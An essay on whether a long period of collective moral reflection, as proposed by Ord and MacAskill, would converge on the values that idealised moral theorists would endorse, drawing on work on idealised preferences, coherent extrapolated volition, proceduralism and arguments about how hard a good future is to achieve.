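# Would a long period of collective moral reflection reach the values that ideal moral theorists would endorse?

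## The claim, and what a long period of reflection would be

The long reflection is a proposed period, after the main risks of extinction are under control, in which humanity works out what future to aim for before it does anything irreversible. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers then at the University of Oxford, made the idea widely known between 2018 and 2022. It belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have to decide what to aim for today, although much depends on what later generations do and nobody yet knows what those generations ought to do. Ord and MacAskill answer that humanity should survive, keep its options open, and leave the hardest moral questions to people with more time and knowledge.

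Giving humanity time to react to new technology, argue about it and agree does not by itself ensure an outcome that careful moral theorists would approve. People might talk honestly for ten thousand years, settle on something mediocre or even monstrous, and be content with it. A sceptic who doubts the outcome for this reason need not think that reflection does harm or that haste would do better.

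### What Ord and MacAskill propose

Ord set out the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, he defined its central term, existential catastrophe, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole range of futures that humanity could still bring about. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. He put the chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. He therefore wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where these risks are low and stay low, then to reflect, and only then to act on its conclusions. This order lets him set moral theory aside for now. The present generation, he said, has to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst, but does not have to find out what goodness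 fundamentally is.

In a note to the book, which *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on reflection before humanity commits itself to one vision of its future. The goal is a final answer to the question of which future is best. That may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the answer on which people would converge under an ideal process of reflection. But Ord allows that convergence may be impossible too, because some disputes may lie "beyond the power of reason to resolve". The aim would then be the best conciliation between the remaining perspectives. In another note he considers a deal in which rival worldviews divide the galaxies between them.

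Ord (2020) is still hopeful in *The Long Reflection*, a magazine extract from the book. He points to the decline of persecution over the centuries and to a late but growing concern for animals, and concludes that people can end the remaining injustices if they survive. He is describing what humanity would be able to do, not predicting that it will.

MacAskill starts from past mistakes. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, introduce their interview with him through Immanuel Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who also thought that women had no place in civil society. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. The present generation, he infers, probably makes errors just as deep. In passages that MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*,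 collected from his interviews, MacAskill imagines a world that has cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and in which perhaps ten billion people debate what is of value for 10,000 years. That sounds extravagant, and he defends it by proportion: a civilisation that may last for billions of years would be doing the equivalent of thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. (Against a single billion years, 10,000 years corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.)

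In another 2018 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested a million years. The proposals therefore range from centuries to a million years, and neither philosopher derives his figure from anything. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and adds that AI able to do intellectual work might fit more than a thousand years of human progress into a few years. MacAskill had already considered using AI this way, but he wanted AI systems to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people kept the judgement, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options.

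In 2018 MacAskill said he hoped that, if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. On this view, the outcome of the reflection is evidence about whether morality has right answers. He too had a fallback, a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing as common sense understands them while other parts pursue pure bliss.

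MacAskill's later work is less hopeful about agreement. When he introduced his book *What We Owe the Future* to 80,000 Hours in 2022, he said that people could affect the long-term future by making sure that there is one and by improving the values that guide it. Improving values would hardly need separate effort if survival and time reliably produced good ones. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse wrote the essay *Convergence and Compromise* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They conclude that most people would probably not converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions. One of the two people who promoted the long reflection thus now accepts a good part of the sceptic's case. He has kept the idea of a safe intermediate state, though. A passage in *peterbarnett's shortform*, evidently by MacAskill, describes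 the long reflection as a relative of what he now calls "viatopia", a waystation from which humanity could navigate well without yet knowing its destination.

### Agreeing and coming to think alike

Both proposals use the word "agree", which can mean two things. Suppose four friends share a house and cook together. Two think it wrong to eat meat and two do not, and after some argument they decide that shared meals will be vegetarian. This is a consensus, a settlement that all four accept although their values are as far apart as before. Now suppose instead that over several years the two meat-eaters come to believe that eating animals is wrong. This is convergence, in which people who start with different values arrive at the same ones. The shared meals are vegetarian in either case, but if the two vegetarians moved out, the other two would have no reason to keep cooking without meat unless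 they had come to believe that eating it is wrong.

Ord's conciliation and MacAskill's compromise are forms of consensus. They may be very good outcomes, and they may be all that anyone can get, but they aren't evidence that anyone has discovered what is worth aiming for, since people also settle because they are tired, outnumbered or afraid of a fight.

A long reflection might also involve only part of humanity. *The Precipice* compares it to the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* observes that most people alive at the time took no part in the Renaissance. The participants in a long reflection might decide that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough. They would then report that humanity had converged when only the participants had.

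### Four questions

Someone who says that a long reflection would work out what matters is usually answering four questions at once.

Would people's values converge at all? If ten billion people reflected separately, would they reach one answer or thousands? This is a question about psychology and argument, and one can ask it without any view about which values are right.

Even if people reached a consensus, it might be wrong, because they could all share a blind spot. What "wrong" means here depends on whether moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, so all of humanity could be mistaken about cruelty, much as it could be mistaken about the age of the Earth. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths, but they can still speak of moral error in a different sense. On the simplest subjectivist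 theory that Forethought discusses, one outcome is better than another just if you prefer it. More refined versions appeal to what an idealised version of you would prefer, and by that standard your present preferences can be badly off. (Philosophers often classify subjectivism as a weak form of realism, but the contrast with independent truth is what matters for convergence.) Ord's "true answer" suits realists, and his ideal process of reflection gives anti-realists something to aim at. *For A Deep Reflection* also denies that the case for reflecting needs realism, because careful thought helps someone who wants to make the universe beautiful, whether or not beauty is objective. That seems right as a case for reflecting, but it gives no assurance that two people who reflect will want the same universe.

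Whether people would act on the conclusions of moral reflection depends heavily on how they want to do good. Philosophers distinguish wanting the good *de re*, which is wanting some particular thing that one happens to think good, from wanting it *de dicto*, which is wanting whatever turns out to be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this in the Forethought essay with Alice, who is moved to help the poor. If her motive is purely *de re*, she won't change her behaviour when she discovers that something else would do more good, because she cares about the poor in particular. If her motive is at least partly *de dicto*, she will change course, and she also has a reason to look for such discoveries.

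A long reflection makes most sense for people who want the good *de dicto*, meaning they want whatever turns out to be good. Many people may not. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who is about to buy their partner a birthday present, but suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people today would mostly find open-ended reflection on the good confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard the self that came out of it as an unwelcome alien. They cite no survey for this, but it is enough to show that people could learn the answer without following it.

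The process might not last long enough to finish. Humanity might go extinct partway through, or a faction might start settling the galaxy while everyone else was still deliberating. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that such a period could begin without people first making the decisions it is meant to examine.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call success on all of the first three counts "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. It means that most people with power come to see what is good and are moved to pursue it. They use "blockers" for events that would defeat even a society on course for WAM-convergence, such as extinction and premature irreversible decisions. Keeping the parts separate helps because their probabilities multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four things has a four-in-five chance of going well, given that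 the ones before it did. The chance that all four go well is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so someone could be optimistic about every step and still expect the whole to fail.

But failure on one count does not always ruin the future. If only a minority converged on the right values and wanted to act on them, they might still get much of what they wanted by bargaining with everyone else. The worst combination probably also involves only one failure, in which people converge on the wrong values, are eager to act on them, and are not interrupted.

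### Whose approval counts

If all of humanity agreed on a moral view, calling that view wrong would require a standard other than humanity's own opinion. Philosophers usually appeal to an idealised theorist, an imagined moral thinker with full information, sound reasoning and ample time. This figure draws on two ideas from twentieth-century philosophy. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act right means that an "ideal observer" would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience involved, has no personal stake or special attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. John Rawls described a method that starts from considered judgements about particular cases ("that punishment was unjust") and general principles that might explain them. Where the two conflict, one revises whichever seems less secure, and repeats this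 until they fit. Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium, and in its wider form one also has to weigh rival theories and the arguments for them. Roughly, the idealised theorist has the knowledge and impartiality of Firth's observer and has completed Rawls's method.

Real moral theorists, even ones as dedicated as Aristotle and Kant, are a poor guide to what this imaginary one would conclude. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what the good society looks like when it is shared with advanced AI.

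Theorists also disagree with one another, and on points that decide what a good future would be. Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, has a clear case, which *For A Deep Reflection* uses. Totalism measures a population by adding up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory first subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare, so that a life adds value only if it rises above that threshold. For *n* people who each have welfare *w*, the two values are

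- totalism: *n* × *w*
- critical level: *n* × (*w* − *c*)

Suppose *c* = 2, and the choice is between ten billion people at welfare 50 and a trillion people at welfare 1. Totalism gives 500 billion for the smaller population and 1,000 billion for the larger, so the larger is twice as good. The critical-level theory gives 480 billion for the smaller and minus 1,000 billion for the larger, so the larger is worse than an empty universe. The two theorists disagree even though neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

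More information and time might resolve disputes like this one, in which case "the idealised theorist" refers to a single verdict, still unknown. Otherwise, there are several idealised theorists with different verdicts, and the sceptic's claim becomes ambiguous. It could mean that *some* ideal theorist would reject humanity's eventual consensus, which is nearly trivial, since any consensus would displease a totalist or a critical-level theorist. It could also mean that *every* ideal theorist might reject it, which is far more interesting and much harder to support. Still, some cases could fit this stronger reading. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had settled other planets a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and one can condemn that without settling population ethics. Cases like this, to which theorists of very different schools would object for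 their own reasons, test the claim best. A deeper difficulty is that two reasonable ways of idealising the same theorist may lead to different verdicts.

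## Whether one person's idealised values are a single thing

A person who had every relevant fact and as much time to think as she liked might end up with different values depending on how she went about her thinking. If so, even a single idealised theorist is not a fixed standard. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in a debate about what makes a life go well for the person living it, which had little to do with humanity's future.

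### Full-information accounts

Subjectivists about well-being tie what is good for you to your own attitudes, which can be mistaken. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Many subjectivists therefore look to the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, an approach called a full-information account.

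Peter Railton proposed an influential version in 1986. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) states it as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, while contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. The formula has two "wants" because the idealised self advises the real one and needn't share his thirst.

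Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gave a similar account of reasons for action. You have a reason to do what your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances. To be fully rational, you must have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and you must deliberate correctly, which includes making your desires more coherent and unified. Smith also thought that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no such reasons at all. Railton's formula allows different people's advisers to give different advice, but each adviser must still have a definite opinion.

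### The objections of Sobel and Rosati

Sobel had already called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To say which life would be best for you, the adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Reading reports is not enough, because some experiences mean little to anyone who has not had them. If the adviser instead lives the lives one after another, its memories of the earlier lives change the later ones. After forty years in a big city, nobody can find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it would then hold many judgements, each made from within a different life, and some would conflict. It is unclear which of its many selves should weigh them.

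More information does not help with this. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A person without them may not value things in anything like the way you do.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued this using choices that would turn us into different people. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts such choices with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes stay the same whichever flavour you choose, so you can compare the two. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, you must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

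Rosati also doubts that the real person has any reason to follow the adviser's wishes. To understand how your bluntness hurts your friends, the adviser must empathise with them. If you lack that empathy, you may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would want him to. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that tying a person's good to her own motivations was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid this sort of alienation. Idealised-self theories lose that advantage if the idealised self's wishes are alien to the real person.

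Norlin points out that Rosati never proves that her adviser is impossible, and that she attacks only accounts on which the adviser knows *everything* about the options. An adviser who knew all that you are capable of knowing might avoid her objections. Shemmer also limits the adviser, to recommending what it could reliably explain to you. In a master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that your ideals about what kind of person to become already belong to your motivations, so advice that appeals to them is not foreign to you. These replies are fairly successful at making the adviser less strange, but less successful at making its verdict unique, because people have more than one ideal and a limited adviser still has to learn things in some order.

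Sobel's argument is also strongest against the claim that all possible lives can be completely ranked. An adviser may be unable to rank a monk's life against an explorer's and still know that both are better than a life of untreated pain.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the same idea to the question of what a superintelligent AI should aim for. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions, so that its programmers would not have to write down their own moral principles, which might be wrong.

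Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Learning that one fact would bring his decision into line with his volition. But suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to design a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of learning before he could answer, and Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would probably give different answers. So the AI needs a rule for computing a volition from Fred's present state of mind. Yudkowsky calls this rule a *dynamic*, which corresponds to an idealisation procedure.

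The dynamic gives people more knowledge, which corrects mistakes like the one about the boxes, and lets them think faster, so they find solutions that would otherwise have taken them another week. It also makes them more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the dynamic does not count the murder as something Fred wants. Finally, the dynamic has people "grow up farther together", because modelling each person alone in a padded cell would leave out everything they learn from one another.

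Yudkowsky expected this to fail in some cases, and he introduced three rough measures of how badly:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If Fred might end up wanting any of several things, depending on chance or on details that nobody can compute, his volition has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas.
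- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first. At long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

The dynamic combines different people's volitions only after this step. It looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement among many volitions that have little spread or muddle and meet no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity may therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering humanity towards one particular future. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's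 lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky meant the dynamic only as a starting point, which humanity's volition could rewrite or replace. (In the same essay, he reconsidered his rules on coherence and moved them out of the starting design because they might make it too hard to change.) But the programmers must still choose the first version, and Yudkowsky admits that different satisfactory first versions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own criterion. This does not trouble him as long as the result is a good place to live. Someone who wanted to know which values are *correct*, however, would have several answers and no way to choose between them.

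### Who chooses the procedure

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what could make one procedure the right one. He had more or less accepted a refined subjectivism, on which something is valuable for you because your idealised attitudes make it so. This view rules out testing a procedure by whether it finds values that exist independently of it. As the philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005, you check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, you would have no reason to check them.

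Sobel's 2009 article suggests part of an answer. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it has no settled attitude to its actual taste, and better information gives him one. This is a good reason to give an idealised self more information, but a much weaker reason to give it more calm, empathy or consistency, which most people also want it to have.

Full information can also lead a person to values they now find strange. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to build vast patterns of light among microscopic machines, which are probably not conscious, and can describe the result only as a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has discovered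 something precious or his values have gone badly wrong.

Carlsmith looks for a procedure that could settle this. A procedure that is correct regardless of your attitudes would have to settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and why it is better to decide calmly than passionately, but the facts don't determine either. You could use the procedure you now prefer, but that treats your opinions about procedures as infallible while leaving all your other values open to correction, and those opinions may well conflict. You could instead use the procedure your idealised self would prefer, but you need a procedure to identify that self. The resulting self's approval of how it came about doesn't help, because anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could also make you believe that the brainwashing was enlightenment.

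Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of you think for a thousand years, and ten more check every step, why not a hundred copies and a billion years? Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave everything to a hypothetical self. They must sometimes decide what to care about, and he thinks these decisions partly create their values. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self.

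Lukas Gloor reaches a similar view in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* and lists the choices more concretely. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment, such as a quiet house with a superintelligent adviser, and a strategy for using it. Even a neutral adviser has to choose how to word things. You could reflect alone, and perhaps grow lonely and strange, or with friends whose values will influence yours. You would also have to decide whether to enhance your mind, and whether you would still trust the person who resulted. In a place where nobody is suffering, you might lose the sense of urgency that made you care about morality.

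All these choices come before the reflection has produced any answers. Gloor infers that someone competent to make them may be just as competent to form convictions about ordinary moral questions now. He calls a person's values *under-defined* if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology still don't pick out one set of values as hers. Values can be under-defined to different degrees, and this can be harmless. He compares this with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and someone who wants to "get fit" may have to choose between the two kinds of fitness, because more study won't reveal which is the real one.

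### The same person in two orders

Consider Marta, who can't decide whether pleasure is all that ultimately matters. Before deciding, she wants to study the best arguments and try an intense new form of bliss. She can do either first.

Suppose she starts with the arguments. She is most struck by Robert Nozick's, about a machine that gives people a perfect but illusory life. She finds she would refuse to plug in, and concludes that real friendship and achievement matter apart from how they feel. She also comes to think that very strong pleasure distorts judgement. When she then tries the bliss, it seems that nothing else could matter, and she puts this down to the distortion.

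Now suppose she starts with the bliss. She concludes that she had badly underrated pleasure because she had never felt anything like it. When she then reads Nozick, she is still reluctant to plug in, but she puts this down to the same kind of failure of imagination that made her underrate pleasure.

Suppose Marta's view starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers mean she favours pleasure alone and negative numbers mean she favours the wider view. The argument would shift her view by −2 and the bliss by +2, but she gives only half weight to whatever conflicts with the view she already holds.

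- Arguments first: 0 − 2 + (½ × 2) = −1
- Bliss first: 0 + 2 − (½ × 2) = +1

Both Martas end up with the same arguments and experiences, and each can explain where the other went wrong. Psychologists have found order effects in real moral judgements too. Gloor mentions a related mechanism, in which you become more attached to your principles each time you bring them into balance with your other beliefs.

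One could object that Marta is reasoning badly, because conclusions about ordinary matters of fact should not depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. She could remove the effect of order by giving everything full weight, and then both orders would end at 0. But she must still decide how much the bliss should count, and if she gave it +3, both orders would end at +1. If moral realism is true, there is a fact about whether bliss is a good guide to value, and at least one of the original Martas got it wrong. If moral realism is false, the weight she gives the bliss is itself one of her values, and perhaps one she has not formed yet.

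### Two replies

The simplest reply is that Marta may choose her own procedure. A commenter under Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* defends this position, arguing that if the process of reflection is underspecified, he gets to specify it, and that he would call the outcome of a process he endorses his true values. Another commenter objects that you could try to factorise a very large number by the best method you can think of, spend a hundred years on it, and still miss a factor. The first commenter answers that a number has its factors whatever method anyone uses, whereas on his view no true values exist independently of the process. I think both are partly right. Without moral realism, the comparison with factorising begs the question. But people do reject procedures they once endorsed when they see the results, so endorsing a procedure today can't settle what someone's true values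 are.

Gloor's account suggests that people will also choose very different procedures for reflection. Someone who finds several moral views equally appealing has little to lose from more open-ended reflection, but someone with a firm conviction could lose it, which would be a real loss by her current values. She may reasonably prefer a cautious procedure that protects what she cares about most. A long reflection that required everyone to be maximally open-minded would therefore favour the first person's approach over the second's.

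A more hopeful reply is that the different results may agree on most things. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can, and every plausible one would consider it a mistake to pour his resources into torturing cats. Similarly, people can call some men bald without knowing exactly where baldness begins. This reply seems right, and it means that idealised values can still serve as a standard on many questions. But agreeing on what to avoid is easier than agreeing on what to build, as Yudkowsky assumes in setting different thresholds for "yes" and "no". Both Martas would object to a future full of agony, but they would disagree about whether to fill the galaxies with pure bliss, which is the kind of question a long reflection is supposed to answer.

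### Letting the process set the standard

Proceduralists conclude instead from these difficulties that a fair process sets the standard, so no theorist's verdict overrides its result. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the best-known version, called discourse ethics, from the 1980s onwards. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. Anyone capable of taking part may join, question any claim and express their needs and wishes without coercion. Habermas insists that people actually hold the discussion, because a philosopher cannot run it alone in his head. An idealised theorist, however well informed, is one more participant with arguments to offer.

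Some people extend this to a society's whole idea of living well. They hold that a society's members have to construct their values together, and that no outsider can discover those values for them. This view is compatible with moral realism, because the moral truth may leave a great deal open, and because people who had correct values imposed on them might never feel the values were their own.

If proceduralists are right, the sceptic can no longer say that humanity deliberated fairly and still reached the wrong values, and has to ask instead how fair the deliberation was. Animals and people who are not yet born cannot take part, although the outcome affects them enormously. Someone has to decide who speaks for them and set the agenda. Different choices may lead to different agreements, just as the order of reading and experience made a difference for Marta. A group can't settle this by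 voting on the best procedure, since it would need a procedure for that vote. Ord, in a comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, says that he would be cautious about formalising moral improvement at all, because a formal design might make it easier to get stuck.

Habermas's theory also covers less than a long reflection would have to. He distinguishes moral questions, about which rules are equally good for everyone, from ethical questions, about what makes a life good, and he expects people to keep disagreeing about the ethical ones. So people in a perfect discourse might agree on how to divide the galaxies fairly but not on what to do with their shares.

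Proceduralists and believers in an idealised theorist would still agree about many of the worst outcomes. Both would condemn settlers who took slavery to other planets, the proceduralist because the enslaved people had no say. They disagree when everyone affected takes part freely and accepts a future that is comfortable but far smaller than it could have been. The totalist thinks this wastes nearly everything of value, while the proceduralist sees no mistake unless someone can point to a flaw in how they reached the agreement.

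## Philosophical arguments for and against agreement between people

Even if each person had one definite set of idealised values, ten billion people might have ten billion different sets. Some philosophers think reasoning leads everyone towards the same conclusions, while others think nothing does. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values, and their argument is meant to hold whether or not moral realism is true.

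### Reasons to expect convergence

Michael Smith bases his claim that fully rational people would share the same desires on the way people talk about reasons. If Anna says there is a reason to keep a certain promise and Ben says there is none, they seem to contradict each other. If each were only reporting what an idealised version of themselves would want, both could be right, just as both can be right when Anna says she is hungry and Ben says he is not. Smith infers that the ordinary idea of a reason presupposes that fully rational people would want the same things.

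People could presuppose this and be mistaken. As evidence that they are not, Smith points out that moral argument often brings people to agree, as it eventually did about slavery. Where a dispute drags on, he suspects that at least one side has taken its opinion from an authority, such as a church, instead of thinking freely with others. But his account of rationality may not support the claim that people would agree. On that account, rational people make their desires more coherent, and very different desires can be coherent. Someone who cares equally about every child and someone who cares far more about her own can both be consistent, and it is hard to see why the search for coherence would favour either.

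A less ambitious argument is that much moral disagreement is about facts. In the Forethought essay's example, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other people disagree because one of them has made a mistake in reasoning that he would admit if somebody pointed it out. Time and information should remove both kinds of disagreement, but they would not remove the one between the totalist and the critical-level theorist.

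In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that three moral traditions that philosophers usually treat as rivals lead to the same principles after some revision. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally want everyone to accept, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared the theorists to people climbing one mountain from different sides. The main step in his argument is the claim that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and that nobody's personal reasons against this are decisive.

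Parfit also predicted that people would largely agree if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If deep disagreement would persist even then, he thought, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths.

Suppose Parfit was right that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism converge. Under his combined theory, people should follow the principles that make things go best, but the theory doesn't specify which outcomes are best. Two theorists could both accept it and agree about promises and violence, but still disagree about how many people there should be. Agreement on the theory would therefore settle more about how people should treat one another than about what they should do with the galaxies.

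### Mackie and Street

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral disagreement between societies is evidence against objective values. Scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence, whereas moral codes mostly reflect ways of life. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. He thought the simplest explanation of moral disagreement is that nobody perceives moral facts.

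A realist can reply that many of these disagreements come from poor reasoning, which is compatible with there being a right answer. The psychologists McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, cite research in which differences in intelligence and in cognitive reflection (the habit of checking one's first intuitive answer) explain much of moral disagreement. They conclude that sceptics about moral knowledge have to show that the disagreement comes from something else. This is a fair reply to Mackie, but it doesn't show that the best reasoners would all agree, or that they would be right if they did.

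Mackie's observation matters for a long reflection even if his conclusion is wrong. If people's ways of life shape their values, people who live very differently for ten thousand years will probably come to value different things. A single worldwide culture might produce agreement in the same way, but its members would have no more reason to trust that agreement than monogamous societies have to trust their approval of monogamy.

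Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006) also concerns agreement unrelated to truth. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for their children, returned favours and avoided injury, and it has deeply shaped what people value now. Street asks how this influence relates to the moral truths that realists believe exist independently of what people value. If there is no relation, people's values could be true only by a remarkable coincidence. If there is one, the realist presumably has to claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation: parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring was objectively good. Reflection can't easily correct for this influence, because people test each of their values against their other values, which evolution has also shaped.

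Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2012 that evolution explains some values much better than others. It easily explains why people favour their relatives, but not why anyone would think that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They think people discovered this impartial principle by reasoning, which evolved because it was useful but can also reach conclusions that don't help survival, as in advanced mathematics. This reply may defend one principle against Street's argument, but it doesn't defend many others. It also implies that morality requires something people evolved to have little desire to do.

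### How much agreement a good future needs

People need to agree on much less if many different futures would be good enough. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that few futures would be. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half that value. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

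"No easy eutopia" is the view that only a narrow range of futures captures most achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't obvious. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, at peace and wonderfully happy, and even animals suffer very little. Most people would surely refuse to risk this on a coin-flip with extinction. In a summary for an online forum, MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, say that their own intuitions favour the common-sense utopia too, but that these intuitions are probably mistaken. (Moorhouse posts as "finm".)

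One of the two main arguments is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, in which case one bad failure would remove most of its value. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth would have a value of only 0.1, even though its average score is 0.82. For example, a society might do everything well except that it mistreats its digital minds. Or it might fill space with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships, which is superb if only pleasure matters but nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too.

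Suppose that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average value is then about 0.03, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that 0.48.

The result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, the average value would be one sixth, or about 0.17. In a comment under the forum summary, Moorhouse agrees that correlation can greatly improve the expected future without improving any factor on its own. This strengthens the case for a long reflection, since wiser people might do better on all the factors at once. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects, however, that no factor in the model can be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

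The other argument is about scale. On a linear view of value, doubling the resources doubles the value if they are used equally well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. People would also have to use the resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

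Many people find it more plausible that value is bounded, meaning that more good things add very little past some point. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still demanding.

| How value works | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Nearly all accessible resources, put to nearly the best use |
| Bounded for the universe as a whole | Much the same |
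| Low bound on what humanity adds, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads anywhere |
| Low bound on what humanity adds, with bads subtracted from goods | Perhaps only a good society of modest size |

A bound on the value of the whole universe hardly helps, because the universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution therefore covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve, and a smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch. When goods and bads count separately, spending one part in 10²² of resources on something bad can keep a future below half the value of the best achievable one. That share is about one star system out of all those humanity could reach.

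The case against convergence becomes much weaker if the value humanity can contribute has a low upper bound and goods can make up for bads. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figures, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. Two groups who both hold the bounded view may never agree about the remaining 0.2, but if they can agree on peace, freedom, prosperity and very little suffering, they already have most of what either wants.

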